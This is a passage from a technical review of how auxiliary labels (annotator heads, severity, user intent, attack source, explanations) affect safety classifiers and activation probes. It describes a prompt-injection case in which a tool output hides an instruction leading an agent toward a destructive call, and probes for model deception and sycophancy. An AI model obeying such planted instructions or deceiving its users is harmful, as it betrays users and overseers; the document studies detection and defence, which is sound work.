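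Majority labels can look random even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose 12 of 18 annotators always consider a certain phrase hateful and the other six never do. If three randomly chosen annotators label each post, the majority will call the phrase harmless in about a quarter of posts. Training a detector to predict each annotator's label separately avoids these contradictions in the training data.

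Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a detector from BERT, with a shared encoder and one head for each annotator. For each post, the loss covers only the annotators who labelled it, and the prediction is the majority vote of all the heads. The baseline was the same encoder trained on the majority label. One dataset contains 27,665 social-media posts that 18 annotators labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The other contains Reddit comments that 82 annotators labelled for emotions.

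They report that the multi-task version matched or beat the baseline on all seven targets, which were hate speech and six emotions. This is among the better-controlled comparisons, because both versions used the same texts and encoder. However, only one of the targets concerns harm, and the result is modest. The clearer benefit was a better measure of uncertainty, since disagreement among the heads predicted disagreement among the human annotators better than the usual confidence estimates did. A platform could use this measure to decide which posts to send to a human.

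Annotators who label few posts create the same problem as rare categories. In the hate-speech data, the average annotator labelled about 4,800 posts, but the number varied widely. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses this by grouping annotators who tend to agree and predicting one label per group. Grouping gives each output more examples while keeping the main differences of opinion. The grouped models outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individual annotators.

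### A graded score built from ten labels

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, replaced the yes/no label with a continuous scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. More than 11,000 annotators rated 50,070 comments on ten graded components of hate speech. A statistical model then combined the ratings into one score per comment while correcting for differences between annotators:

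log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that an annotator gives rating k on one component, θ is the comment's hate score, δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on that component, α is the annotator's reluctance to give high ratings, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving from rating k − 1 to k. For a comment with θ = 1 on a component with δ = 0.2 and τₖ = 0, a reluctant annotator with α = 0.5 is e^0.3, or 1.3, times as likely to choose rating k as rating k − 1. For an annotator who gives high ratings more readily, with α = −0.5, the ratio is e^1.3, or 3.7. The model can therefore assign one score to a comment even though its annotators gave it different ratings.

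Kennedy and colleagues trained one network to predict the score directly and others to predict the ten components, from which the formula calculates the score. Predicting the components raised the correlation with the true score from 0.839 to 0.843. Replacing BERT with a stronger language model, RoBERTa, had raised it by 0.015, almost four times as much. Treating the ratings as ordered steps gave a correlation of 0.841, slightly lower than treating them as unrelated categories. The networks that predicted components also took each annotator's estimated reluctance as an input, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this input from that of the ten labels. Kennedy and colleagues did not test whether these changes improve a yes/no verdict.

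### Severity levels in guard models

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, ran the most direct test of severity as an auxiliary target for a guard model. They defined four levels of harm for each of 11 topics. On privacy, for example, a general discussion of how to invade someone's privacy is level 1 and an actionable guide is level 4. The training set has 35,575 requests and 16,722 replies with yes/no labels, plus 2,600 replies with severity labels. They trained two language models with and without the severity task:

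| Model | Severity task | F1 for replies, three public sets | Harmful replies caught, own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Yes | 84.1 | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | No | 84.5 | 78.9% |
| Phi-3, 3 billion parameters | Yes | 82.9 | 76.4% |
| Phi-3, 3 billion parameters | No | 83.1 | 76.7% |

The severity task slightly lowered three of the four scores, and every difference is small enough to be due to chance. Yin and colleagues write in their abstract that including severity levels in training significantly improves detection. But they say in their discussion of this experiment that the task has little or no influence, and the scores support this second claim.

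The abstract's claim may hold for the training texts rather than the labels. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned separate language models to write replies at each severity level, then replaced some of the detector's training replies with generated ones that an earlier version of the detector had missed. The training set stayed the same size, but the larger model's F1 rose from 82.1 to 84.1 and its detection rate from 75.9% to 79.2%. Harmful replies of varied severity seem to have helped, whether or not the detector learned to predict severity.

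The experiment does not rule out a benefit from severity labels. The labels covered only 5% of the training examples and were weak, since each reply's severity level came from the model that wrote it. Labelling all 16,722 replies would have been a stronger test.

Adding the yes/no tasks greatly improved severity prediction. A model trained only to predict severity reached a macro F1 of 69.3, while the full model reached 78.4. The yes/no tasks added more than 50,000 examples to the 2,600 with severity labels, so much of this gain probably came from the extra texts. An operator who needs severity grades still has good reason to train on both tasks, because the yes/no output is a poor substitute for them. The larger model's average probability for "unsafe" was above 0.9 at all four severity levels, so raising the threshold would not reliably identify the worst replies.

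Qwen3Guard has a coarser scale, with a "controversial" class between "safe" and "unsafe". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and texts on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The class therefore marks texts whose label depends on how strictly one defines "unsafe", but it adds no human judgement.

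The developers compared a version with 4 billion parameters with one trained on only two classes. In strict mode, controversial texts count as unsafe, and in loose mode they count as safe. These are the average F1 scores over seven test sets each for requests and replies:

| Version | Requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| Three classes, strict mode | 85.6 | 83.1 |
| Three classes, loose mode | 85.1 | 81.1 |
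| Three classes, better mode for each test | 89.4 | 83.4 |

Neither fixed mode improves on the two-class model for requests. The gain of 3.6 points appears only when the developers choose the mode separately for each test, after seeing the scores. An operator who knows that a policy is strict or lenient could make a similar choice, so the class is useful. But moving the two-class model's threshold might have the same effect, and the developers did not test this. For replies, strict mode gains a point on average, mostly from one test of models' written reasoning, where F1 rises from 77.1 to 82.5. The average gain on the other six tests is 0.2 points.

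### How many categories to use

A larger set of categories can separate more cues but leaves fewer examples of each category. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, has 19 harm categories and three severity levels. Some of the categories tend to occur together. Economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, insults overlap with discrimination, and privacy violations overlap with cybercrime. Most other pairs have low or negative correlations, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the categories distinguish different kinds of harm.

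The correlations are low partly for arithmetic reasons. If every harmful pair belonged to exactly one of 19 equally common categories, any two categories would have a correlation of −1/18, or about −0.06, even if a detector needed the same features for both. The correlations can therefore identify labels that duplicate each other, as with the two kinds of crime, but not which labels would help a detector learn something new.

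Ji and colleagues trained a guard model on the severity labels. It correctly classified 93% of pairs from their own dataset, compared with 88% for Llama Guard 2. They did not train a version on the yes/no label alone, so the lead may come only from training on data similar to the test data. The model was weakest on minor harm, with an F1 of 49, compared with 81 for moderate and 67 for severe harm.

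Stepanov and Smechov arranged Opir's 996 labels in three levels of 16, 126 and 854. They had a language model write 30 unsafe requests for each label, then added harder variants, translations and public data. Opir, like GLiGuard, takes its labels as input, so training on one label can help it recognise rarer labels with similar names. Thirty examples would be very few for training a separate head for each label. A branch of harmless labels, covering topics such as harm prevention and defensive cybersecurity, is meant to reduce false alarms.

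The finer labels did not make Opir reliable at naming categories. Its large model averaged 54% accuracy over 17 category tests, ahead of GLiGuard's 40%. On the main OR-Bench set, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, it scored 50% to GLiGuard's 73%. Stepanov and Smechov attribute the lower score to Opir spreading such requests over its broader categories. Opir's binary versions use different networks and less data, so the effect of the 996 labels on its safety verdict is unknown.

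da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, went the other way and merged categories. They used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 requests and trained much smaller models to reproduce its labels. Starting from a public standard with 12 hazards, they merged those with too little public data and those that seemed to share cues. Violence and weapons became "physical harm", for example, and hate joined defamation. Seven categories remained. Self-harm stayed separate because its cues did not fit any other group, although it had only about 1,300 examples.

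To keep training from neglecting rare categories, da Cruz Filho and colleagues multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. This gave self-harm examples roughly eight times their normal weight. When they removed the weighting from a small convolutional network, F1 for self-harm fell from 57 to 20 and the share of harmful requests caught fell from 49% to 26%. False alarms also fell, from 17% to 9%, so part of the change came from the network answering "safe" more often. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost recall.

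Scores did not depend only on the number of examples. The three best small neural models tested by Da Cruz Filho and colleagues scored 54 to 67 on self-harm, the rarest category, but only 30 to 35 on non-violent crime. Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern, scoring 68 on self-harm and 38 on non-violent crime. They suspect that the weak categories are poorly defined, in which case more examples would not help much.

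Their models have no separate yes/no output, and a request counts as unsafe if its score in any category exceeds that category's threshold. Merging two harmful categories therefore never changes the correct verdict for a request, but it can hide a cue specific to one of them. They did not test a model trained on the original 12 hazards or one trained only on "safe" and "unsafe", so their results do not show whether training on seven categories detects harm better than either alternative.

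## Predicting the user's intent or the source of an attack before the verdict

Whether a request or action is harmful often depends on a simpler fact, such as what the user is trying to obtain or whether a hidden instruction caused an agent's action. Some developers therefore train a detector to predict that fact before giving its verdict. Unlike a design with parallel heads, this sequential design includes the first prediction in the text the model uses to produce its verdict.

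### How an early error reaches the verdict

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) describes a request in which the user asks a model to play a chemistry professor and explain how to make a fictional substance, described as similar to the poison ricin but safe and legal. One detector wrote that the user wanted to describe the creation of a hypothetical substance, and it labelled the request safe. Another wrote that the substance was similar to ricin, which is highly toxic, and correctly labelled the request harmful. Both detectors still had the full request as input when they produced the verdict, but the first detector's summary had repeated the fictional framing and omitted the similarity to ricin.

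Writing down a single interpretation also discards uncertainty. Suppose a model gives a harmless reading of a request a probability of 55% and a harmful reading 45%. It would call the request harmful with a probability of 5% under the harmless reading and 95% under the harmful one. A detector that weighs both readings puts the probability of harm at 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 95% = 45.5% and flags the request at a threshold of 30%. A sequential detector that writes down the more likely reading and relies on it puts the probability at 5% and does not flag the request. This loss of uncertainty matters most to operators who set their own thresholds, and F1, the measure Ferrao and colleagues use, does not capture it.

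The stated intent influences the verdict but doesn't fully determine it, so a detector can predict the intent correctly and still give the wrong verdict. When one user asked whether the model was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities, two detectors described the intent in almost the same words, but one labelled the question harmful and the other safe.

### Human-written intents for difficult requests

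Ferrao and colleagues built a dataset called AIMS from WildGuard's data to test whether intent labels improve detection. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training requests, applied them to the rest, and kept requests whose average predicted probability of harm was between 35% and 65%. Six students, who did not see the original labels, wrote one sentence about what each user wanted and rated harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to "safe" or "harmful". The final dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests.

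Annotators' agreement on the binary harm label was only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1, but the researchers had selected borderline requests. The new labels contradicted WildGuard's original ones for 27.5% of requests. A detector trained on AIMS could therefore improve because of better harm labels, even if the intents add nothing.

The most direct test of the intents used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Ferrao and colleagues fine-tuned one version to write only the harm label and another to write the human intent followed by the label. They also tried both formats without fine-tuning, with and without step-by-step reasoning first. The scores are average F1 on two validation sets, from ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0:

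| Version | Label only | Intent, then label |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, direct answer | 63.1 | 67.0 |
| No fine-tuning, reasoning first | 68.7 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuned on AIMS | 66.8 | 75.0 |

The fine-tuned version that states the intent outperforms the other by 8.2 points. A longer answer alone probably does not explain the gap, because the untrained model gained nothing from combining reasoning with an intent. The better labels cannot explain it either, because both fine-tuned versions were trained on the same requests and harm labels.

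The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each version and reported the best score on these same validation sets. They tested only the intent version on the five final test sets, where it averaged 79.2. The label-only version may also have had too little to learn from, since AIMS is small and each example had only a short harm label. The researchers did not add intents to WildGuard's full training set, where harm labels are plentiful and the benefit could be much smaller.

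### Training on wrong intents

Fine-tuning on correct intents does not teach a model which plausible alternatives to avoid. Ferrao and colleagues therefore tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred answer was the human intent and label. To find answers to reject, they followed three steps:

1. The fine-tuned model wrote ten possible intents for each request.
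2. The researchers discarded the labels that came with them and had the model predict a new label from each intent.
3. In one version, they rejected intents that led to the wrong label. In another, they rejected intents that led to the right label but misrepresented what the user wanted, according to a separate language model.

The selected models averaged 81.2 when the rejected intents led to wrong labels and 80.9 when they were merely unfaithful, compared with 79.2 before DPO. These scores overstate the benefit because each comes from the best of ten runs, chosen on the validation sets, with a different set of generated intents in each run. Over all ten runs, the averages were 79.5 and 78.6, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3 points. A developer who ran the procedure once should therefore expect almost no gain from rejecting intents that lead to wrong labels, and perhaps a small loss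 from rejecting unfaithful ones.

### Adding intents to copied reasoning

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". Ferrao and colleagues gave the teacher the correct harm label and had it write a short justification for the student to learn. In one condition, the student learned only the justification and the label. In the other two, it also learned the user's intent, which came either from the teacher or from a human annotator.

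Ferrao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of teacher and student. The condition with human intents scored highest in six of them, and the condition with the teacher's intents in three. They present these nine results as support for intent labels, but two of the three conditions included an intent, so one of those two would come first in about eight of the 12 combinations even if all three conditions were equally good. In that case, human intents would come first in six or more combinations about 18% of the time, if the combinations were independent.

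A more informative comparison kept the requests, teacher, student and training procedure the same. With WildGuard's original harm labels, the student scored 80.0. Replacing them with the new human harm labels raised the score to 81.1, and adding human intents raised it to 82.2. On these figures, correcting the main label helped as much as adding the auxiliary one, but each gain was only 1.1 points, about the same as the variation between DPO runs.

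### Rewarding a faithful intent

The best-performing detector in the study learned through reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same request, here 16, and a program scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. Ferrao and colleagues multiplied four scores to get the reward:

reward = format × label × length × intent

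The label score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The intent score is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how well a judge model thinks the stated intent matches the human version. The length score halves the reward if the intent is much longer or shorter than the human version. A wrong verdict makes the total reward 0 regardless of the intent score, while a well-formatted answer with the right verdict and a partly accurate intent of normal length gets 0.5.

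The comparison version used only the format and label scores. Both versions reasoned first, stated an intent and then gave a verdict, so the difference between them is a fairly direct measure of what the reward for a faithful intent adds:

| Reward | WildGuard | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and label | 87.1 | 90.4 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
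| Format, label, length and intent | 86.3 | 95.8 | 80.8 | 74.3 | 80.9 | 83.6 |

The average gain of 1.8 points comes mainly from XSTest and ToxicChat, while scores on WildGuard and Aegis fell. The 95% intervals for the averages, 80.7 to 83.0 and 82.4 to 84.7, overlap slightly. They reflect the choice of test examples but not variation between training runs. Starting from the fine-tuned model instead of the original Llama gave 82.6 with the full reward, so changing the training set-up can shift the result by a point.

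The judge also makes the results harder to interpret. It has 27 billion parameters and the detector has 8 billion, so the detector may have benefited from the larger model's ability to interpret each request as well as from the human intents. The judge's decisions to reject an intent matched a human expert's in 74% of a sample of 100, compared with 80% agreement between two people.

The whole study concerns requests, so whether stating the user's intent first would improve the detection of harmful replies is still untested.

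### Tracing a tool call to its cause

For agents, an intermediate fact can identify why an action is dangerous. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, built TS-Guard to check each tool call before the agent carries it out. It analyses the record so far and then answers three questions in order:

- Is the user's request malicious?
- Is the planned call linked to an attack by a third party, such as an instruction hidden in a tool's output?
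- Is the call safe, controversial or clearly unsafe?

In one example, a user wants advice on communication and relationships. A therapy-advice tool returns an ordinary result followed by an instruction to "manage" a named patient's psychological records. The agent then plans to call a tool named DestructiveMaintenance. The user's request is harmless, but the planned call is unsafe and linked to the attack. Calling the therapy-advice tool again would be safe, even with the hidden instruction still in the interaction history.

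Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard with GRPO from Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The reward starts at 1 and loses one third for each wrong answer. It therefore gives the safety rating no priority over the two auxiliary answers, unlike the reward for AIMS. Suppose the model writes three answers for the same tool call:

| Correct answers | Three-part reward | Compared with the average | Safety-only reward | Compared with the average |
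|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rating only | 0.33 | Below | 1 | Above |
| Request and attack link only | 0.67 | Equal | 0 | Below |
| All three | 1 | Above | 1 | Above |

The three-part reward makes the answer in the top row less likely, although that answer's safety rating is correct. Such answers are probably uncommon, since a model that misjudges both possible causes will seldom rate the call correctly. The three-part reward helps when all the answers in a group have the same safety rating, because it still favours those that identify the cause correctly, while a safety-only reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

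Mou and colleagues compared the two reward designs and report that the three-part reward consistently improved F1 and reduced false alarms, but they show this only in a chart and give no numbers in the text. The single-task version predicted only the safety rating, so part of the gain could come from stating the two causes first rather than from the reward. A version that answered all three questions but earned a reward only for the safety rating would separate these effects.

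TS-Guard also beat GPT-4o and two Qwen models on the two auxiliary questions. The paper presents this as evidence that the three-part reward provides better supervision. However, none of the other models was trained on TS-Guard's training data, and the test did not include a version of TS-Guard with a safety-only reward, so the result adds nothing to the ablation.

### What TS-Guard's test scores measure

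TS-Guard's main test scores are high, but one of the three test sets comes from the same source as most of its training data. Of the 2,193 training examples, 1,520 come from Agent Security Bench (ASB), a collection of simulated attacks on agents. Mou and colleagues used three of ASB's subject areas for training and the other seven for testing. The scores are F1 with controversial calls counted as unsafe:

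| Test set | TS-Guard | Qwen2.5 before training | Best other system | Same source as training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 90.2 | 80.2 | 86.4 | No |
| ASB | 94.8 | 63.0 | 63.0 | Yes |
| AgentDojo | 86.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 | No |

TS-Guard's lead over the best other system is by far the largest on ASB. Mou and colleagues found no near-duplicates between the training and test data, but ASB's training and test parts still use the same method of constructing attacks and the same labelling rule. AgentDojo is a better test of how well a detector handles new attacks. It hides instructions in the data an agent reads, and the harmful actions use ordinary tools such as email. The untrained model caught 99% of the unsafe calls there but raised so many false alarms that its F1 was only 50.5.

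The scores also depend on whether the controversial class counts as safe or unsafe. When it counts as safe, TS-Guard's F1 falls to 55.9 on AgentHarm, 77.4 on ASB and 68.3 on AgentDojo, and GPT-4o scores higher than TS-Guard on AgentHarm and AgentDojo. AgentDojo has no controversial labels, so the drop there means TS-Guard rated many clearly unsafe calls as controversial.

The auxiliary labels overlap heavily with the main one. In AgentHarm, every tool call made for a malicious request counts as controversial or unsafe, and every call made for a harmless request counts as safe. In ASB, a call counts as controversial or unsafe exactly when it uses one of the attacker's tools. Predicting the cause is therefore nearly the same task as giving the verdict, and TS-Guard's F1 scores on ASB are close, at 95.0 for the attack link and 94.8 for safety. The auxiliary labels mainly add whether the cause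 is a malicious request or an attack, much as a harm category splits the "harmful" label into kinds.

The additional answers are more clearly useful to the agent than to the detector. Mou and colleagues sent TS-Guard's output back to the agent so that it could change its plan. Hidden instructions in ASB succeeded 26.0% of the time when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the full output, including the analysis and both causes. The agent also completed more of its legitimate tasks with the full output. An operator might therefore want the extra labels even if they did not improve detection.

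### Failure types for whole agent runs

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, labels unsafe runs by the source of the risk, the agent's failure and the resulting harm. If an agent pays the wrong person because it guessed which of three contacts the user meant, the source is the agent's own reasoning, the failure is acting without confirmation and the harm is financial. The developers trained separate models to predict the safety verdict and these labels, so their results don't show whether training on one task improves the other.

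A later version combined the two. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes detectors that learned to write an explanation before their answer, using about 1,000 training examples with explanations by GPT-5.4. One model with 4 billion parameters gives only the safety verdict, and a unified model of the same size also learned the diagnosis:

| Model | ATBench precision | ATBench recall | ATBench F1 | R-Judge precision | R-Judge recall | R-Judge F1 |
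|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 69.2 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 91.7 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Verdict and diagnosis | 79.8 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 93.9 | 87.6 | 90.6 |

The evidence is mixed for the developers' conclusion that learning the diagnosis improves the verdict. F1 rose by 3.4 points on ATBench, which they built with the same kind of data generator as the training set. It fell by 2.1 points on R-Judge, an older benchmark from another group. Precision rose and recall fell on both, so the unified model seems to raise fewer alarms overall. Raising the threshold on the verdict-only model might have a similar effect, but it probably wouldn't produce the whole gain on ATBench, where accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.4%.

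It is also unclear how the diagnosis could have helped, because the unified model is bad at it. It identified the failure type in 9.5% of unsafe runs, compared with 27.5% for a model specialised in diagnosis. Guessing among the 14 failure types of the original *AgentDoG* would be right about 7% of the time if they were equally common. The unified model scored 24.1% on the source of the risk, and the specialised one scored 75.2%. If the labels did improve the verdict, they did so without providing reliable intermediate facts. Differences in training could also be responsible, and the developers say they did not tune the unified model carefully for diagnosis.

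### Explanations as training targets

An explanation is a broader target than an intent or a failure type because it can include any fact relevant to the verdict. It also makes the output much longer, so it is a good test of whether length matters. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (*Safety Through Reasoning*, 2025) trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on WildGuard's data. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, had received the correct labels and written an explanation for each.

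One version learned only the labels. Others learned to write an explanation before the label, either about 300 tokens long or a single sentence of about 15 tokens. In a dual-mode version, half the training examples had explanations and the rest had only labels, with a marker indicating which kind of answer to give. An operator can use the same marker to switch explanations on or off.

| Training | Output in use | F1, requests | F1, replies | Average |
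|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Label | 83.4 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| Full explanations | Explanation, then label | 84.6 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| One-sentence explanations | Sentence, then label | 84.2 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Dual-mode | Label | 84.9 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Dual-mode | Explanation, then label | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.6 |

The gains must have come through training rather than from longer output. The single sentence worked as well as an explanation 20 times as long, and the dual-mode version did equally well while outputting only a label. That version scored 1.5 points higher than the label-only version, which has the same kind of output. These results are also some of the more relevant evidence for detecting harmful replies, where the gain was 1.3 points.

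The gain may still be partly due to chance. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained explanation models on four different random sets of 5,000 examples, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points overall and 0.7 on replies. If the versions in the table vary as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points overall and 1.0 on replies. The overall gain would then be about twice the standard deviation, while the gain on replies would be well within the range expected from chance.

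Writing the explanation may be more useful when the safety policy changes. On tests with policies that differed from the training policy, the dual-mode version scored 86.8 with explanations and 85.5 without. Full explanations increased the time per example by 171%, and single-sentence explanations increased it by 35%.

The training method can matter as much as the target. On the five tests for AIMS, Llama scored 79.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on intents and 81.8 after reinforcement learning with a reward for format and label only. This 2.6-point gain exceeds the 1.8 points gained from rewarding a faithful intent, although the reinforcement-learning version also reasoned before answering. Mou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning alone generalised better than fine-tuning. But when Sreedhar and colleagues applied GRPO to difficult examples after fine-tuning on explanations,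 the overall score fell.

More recent detectors still reason before the verdict but do not write the reasoning out as text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-GUARD, which represents its reasoning as internal numbers and learned from a detector that writes explanations. On harmful requests, LR-GUARD scored higher than that detector in two of three tests on familiar data and four of six on unfamiliar data. This again suggests that a detector can benefit from explanations in training without writing them in use, although LR-GUARD still does extra computation before its verdict.

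## Probes on internal activations trained on several behaviours

An auxiliary target can improve a guard model because training on it changes parameters the model also uses to predict the main target. A probe normally leaves the monitored model unchanged, so its targets can influence each other only inside the probe. A linear probe, the simplest kind, has no parameters that two targets could share, so adding a second target does not help it learn the first.

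### How a linear probe learns

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and high-stakes situations. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their deception probe shows the usual procedure:

1. They took 306 true facts and put each after two system prompts, one describing an honest assistant and one a deceptive assistant.
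2. They cut the last five words from each fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and ran both versions through the model.
3. At one layer, they recorded the 4,096 activations for each word fragment of the answer and rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
4. They fitted a logistic regression that tells the two versions apart.

The two answers are identical, so the probe has to rely on how the system prompt changed the model's internal state.

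The logistic regression gives each text a score s = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, and converts the score into a probability. Training minimises the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, plus a penalty ρ|w|² that keeps the weights small. The probe has 4,096 weights and only about 490 training texts, so without the penalty many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly.

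### Why separate linear heads do not help each other

A developer who wants to detect several behaviours can give each its own weights and train them all on one joint loss:

J = Σₖ λₖ (Σᵢ mᵢₖ ℓ(wₖ·hᵢ + bₖ, yᵢₖ) + ρₖ|wₖ|²)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for text i, and yᵢₖ is its label for behaviour k. As before, λₖ is the weight of the target, and the mask mᵢₖ is 0 if the label is missing.

Suppose behaviour 1 is deception and behaviour 2 is sycophancy. The deception weights w₁ and b₁ appear only in the k = 1 part of the sum, where the activations are fixed numbers. The sycophancy part doesn't depend on w₁ or b₁, so for any sycophancy weights it only adds a constant to J. Neither adding a constant nor multiplying by a positive λ₁ moves a function's minimum, so the values of w₁ and b₁ that minimise J also minimise the deception loss alone. The penalty ensures that there is only one such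 minimum, so joint and separate training produce the same deception probe.

Adding texts labelled only for other behaviours does not help either. A text with only a sycophancy label is masked out of the deception loss, and there is no shared encoder for it to improve. WildGuard seemed to detect harmful replies better after training on requests that had no reply, but a linear probe for harmful replies would gain nothing from such requests.

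The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum and that everything except the weights stays the same. A joint run can give a different probe if the developer chose one layer for all behaviours, stopped training early or rescaled the activations using the combined data. A softmax output also breaks the separation because it forces the probabilities of all behaviours to add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others.

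Labels for other behaviours can also affect a linear probe by supplying its negative examples. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, fits one logistic regression per behaviour and uses examples of all the other behaviours as negatives. Each probe therefore learns what distinguishes its behaviour from other harmful ones, which may differ from what distinguishes it from ordinary text.

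### What makes targets share

Developers can make the targets depend on one another in four main ways:

- **A common hidden layer.** Trainable layers transform the activations before they reach the heads, as in Alibaba's PGuard.
- **A low-rank constraint.** All the weight lists must be combinations of a few common directions.
- **A shared penalty.** For example, adding γ Σₖ|wₖ − w̄|² to the loss, where w̄ is the average of all the weight lists, pulls the probes towards each other.
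- **Fine-tuning the monitored model.** The activations are then no longer fixed, so every target can change them. This gives up much of a probe's appeal, because the developer must either alter the model in use or run a second copy.

A probe with several outputs does not necessarily share features between them. *GAVEL* (2026) trains one classifier on hidden states to predict which elements of behaviour each token shows, such as posing as a human or using a payment tool. Rules then combine these elements into a verdict. The elements would share features if such a classifier had a hidden layer, but if it had only a linear layer with an independent output per element, it would be equivalent to a set of separate probes.

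The low-rank version is the easiest to analyse. It replaces each weight list with

wₖ = B aₖ,

where B holds r directions that all behaviours share and aₖ holds r numbers specific to behaviour k. For two behaviours and 4,096 activations, separate probes have 8,192 weights. With r = 1, they have 4,096 shared weights plus one multiplier each.

The constraint has an effect only if r is smaller than the number of behaviours, because otherwise B can represent every separate solution, as Wu and colleagues proved for linear tasks. A penalty on the size of B and the aₖ encourages sharing even when r is large, because it is smaller by a factor of √2 when two behaviours use the same direction than when they use perpendicular ones.

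### A two-behaviour example

Suppose the main target is concealment, with 100 labelled examples, and the auxiliary target is falsification, with 900. For simplicity, assume the probe is trained with squared error and the activations are uncorrelated with equal variance. The loss for each behaviour is then nₖ|wₖ − ŵₖ|² plus a constant, where nₖ is the number of labels and ŵₖ is the weight vector that separate training would find.

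Let separate training give (1, 0) for falsification and (0.8, 0.6) for concealment. The angle between these directions is φ = 36.9°. With r = 1, both behaviours must use a single direction, and the best one lies at an angle θ from the falsification direction, where

tan 2θ = 100 sin 2φ / (900 + 100 cos 2φ) = 96 / 928.

This gives θ = 3.0°, so the larger set of labels almost entirely determines the shared direction. Whether that helps depends on the true direction of concealment, which the developer does not know. The table gives the cosine similarity between the concealment probe and the true direction in two cases:

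| Training | Both behaviours truly have the same direction | The true directions are 36.9° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Shared, 100 falsification labels | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shared, 900 falsification labels | 0.999 | 0.83 |

Sharing removes the 36.9° gap in the middle column, which was noise from having only 100 labels, but makes the probe worse in the right-hand column, where the gap was real. If the two estimated directions were perpendicular, the shared direction would be the falsification direction and the multiplier for concealment would be zero, so the concealment probe would give every text the same score.

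*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) proves more generally that the information a shared layer carries about each label, summed over all labels, cannot exceed the layer's capacity plus the overlap between the labels. Suppose the layer can carry one bit, and there are two yes/no labels that are each "yes" half the time. If the labels are unrelated, the overlap is zero, and the layer can carry at most half a bit about each on average. If they always agree, the overlap is one bit, and the layer can carry full information about both. But a label that always agrees with the main one can only help to average out annotation errors, so the labels most worth adding need some capacity of their own.

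### When a probe has enough labels already

Sharing can reduce the error that comes from having too few main labels, so it matters how large that error is. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured it for six targets, including sycophancy, jailbreaks and false statements. They trained a separate probe for each target on 20 language models, with between 32 and a million labels. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, one type of probe closely followed this formula:

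error = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

The error is 1 minus AUROC, D is the number of labels and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. F is the error that remains however many labels the probe has, and it equals 0.15 × N^−0.22. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives:

| Labels | Predicted AUROC | Gain from doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.676 | 0.069 |
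| 10,000 | 0.856 | 0.022 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.003 |

An auxiliary target as valuable as a second set of main labels would therefore help considerably with 1,000 labels but hardly at all with 100,000. These predictions are approximate, since the formula's values differed from the measured errors by 0.03 on average.

Probes on larger models have less room for improvement. A probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best possible error on the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 240 on the one with 72 billion. Wu and Wei made their datasets difficult by pairing texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. On several publicly available safety datasets, 32 labels were enough for a nearly perfect AUROC. An auxiliary target is therefore most likely to help a probe for a rare behaviour on a small model, if it helps at all.

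### One label over varied examples

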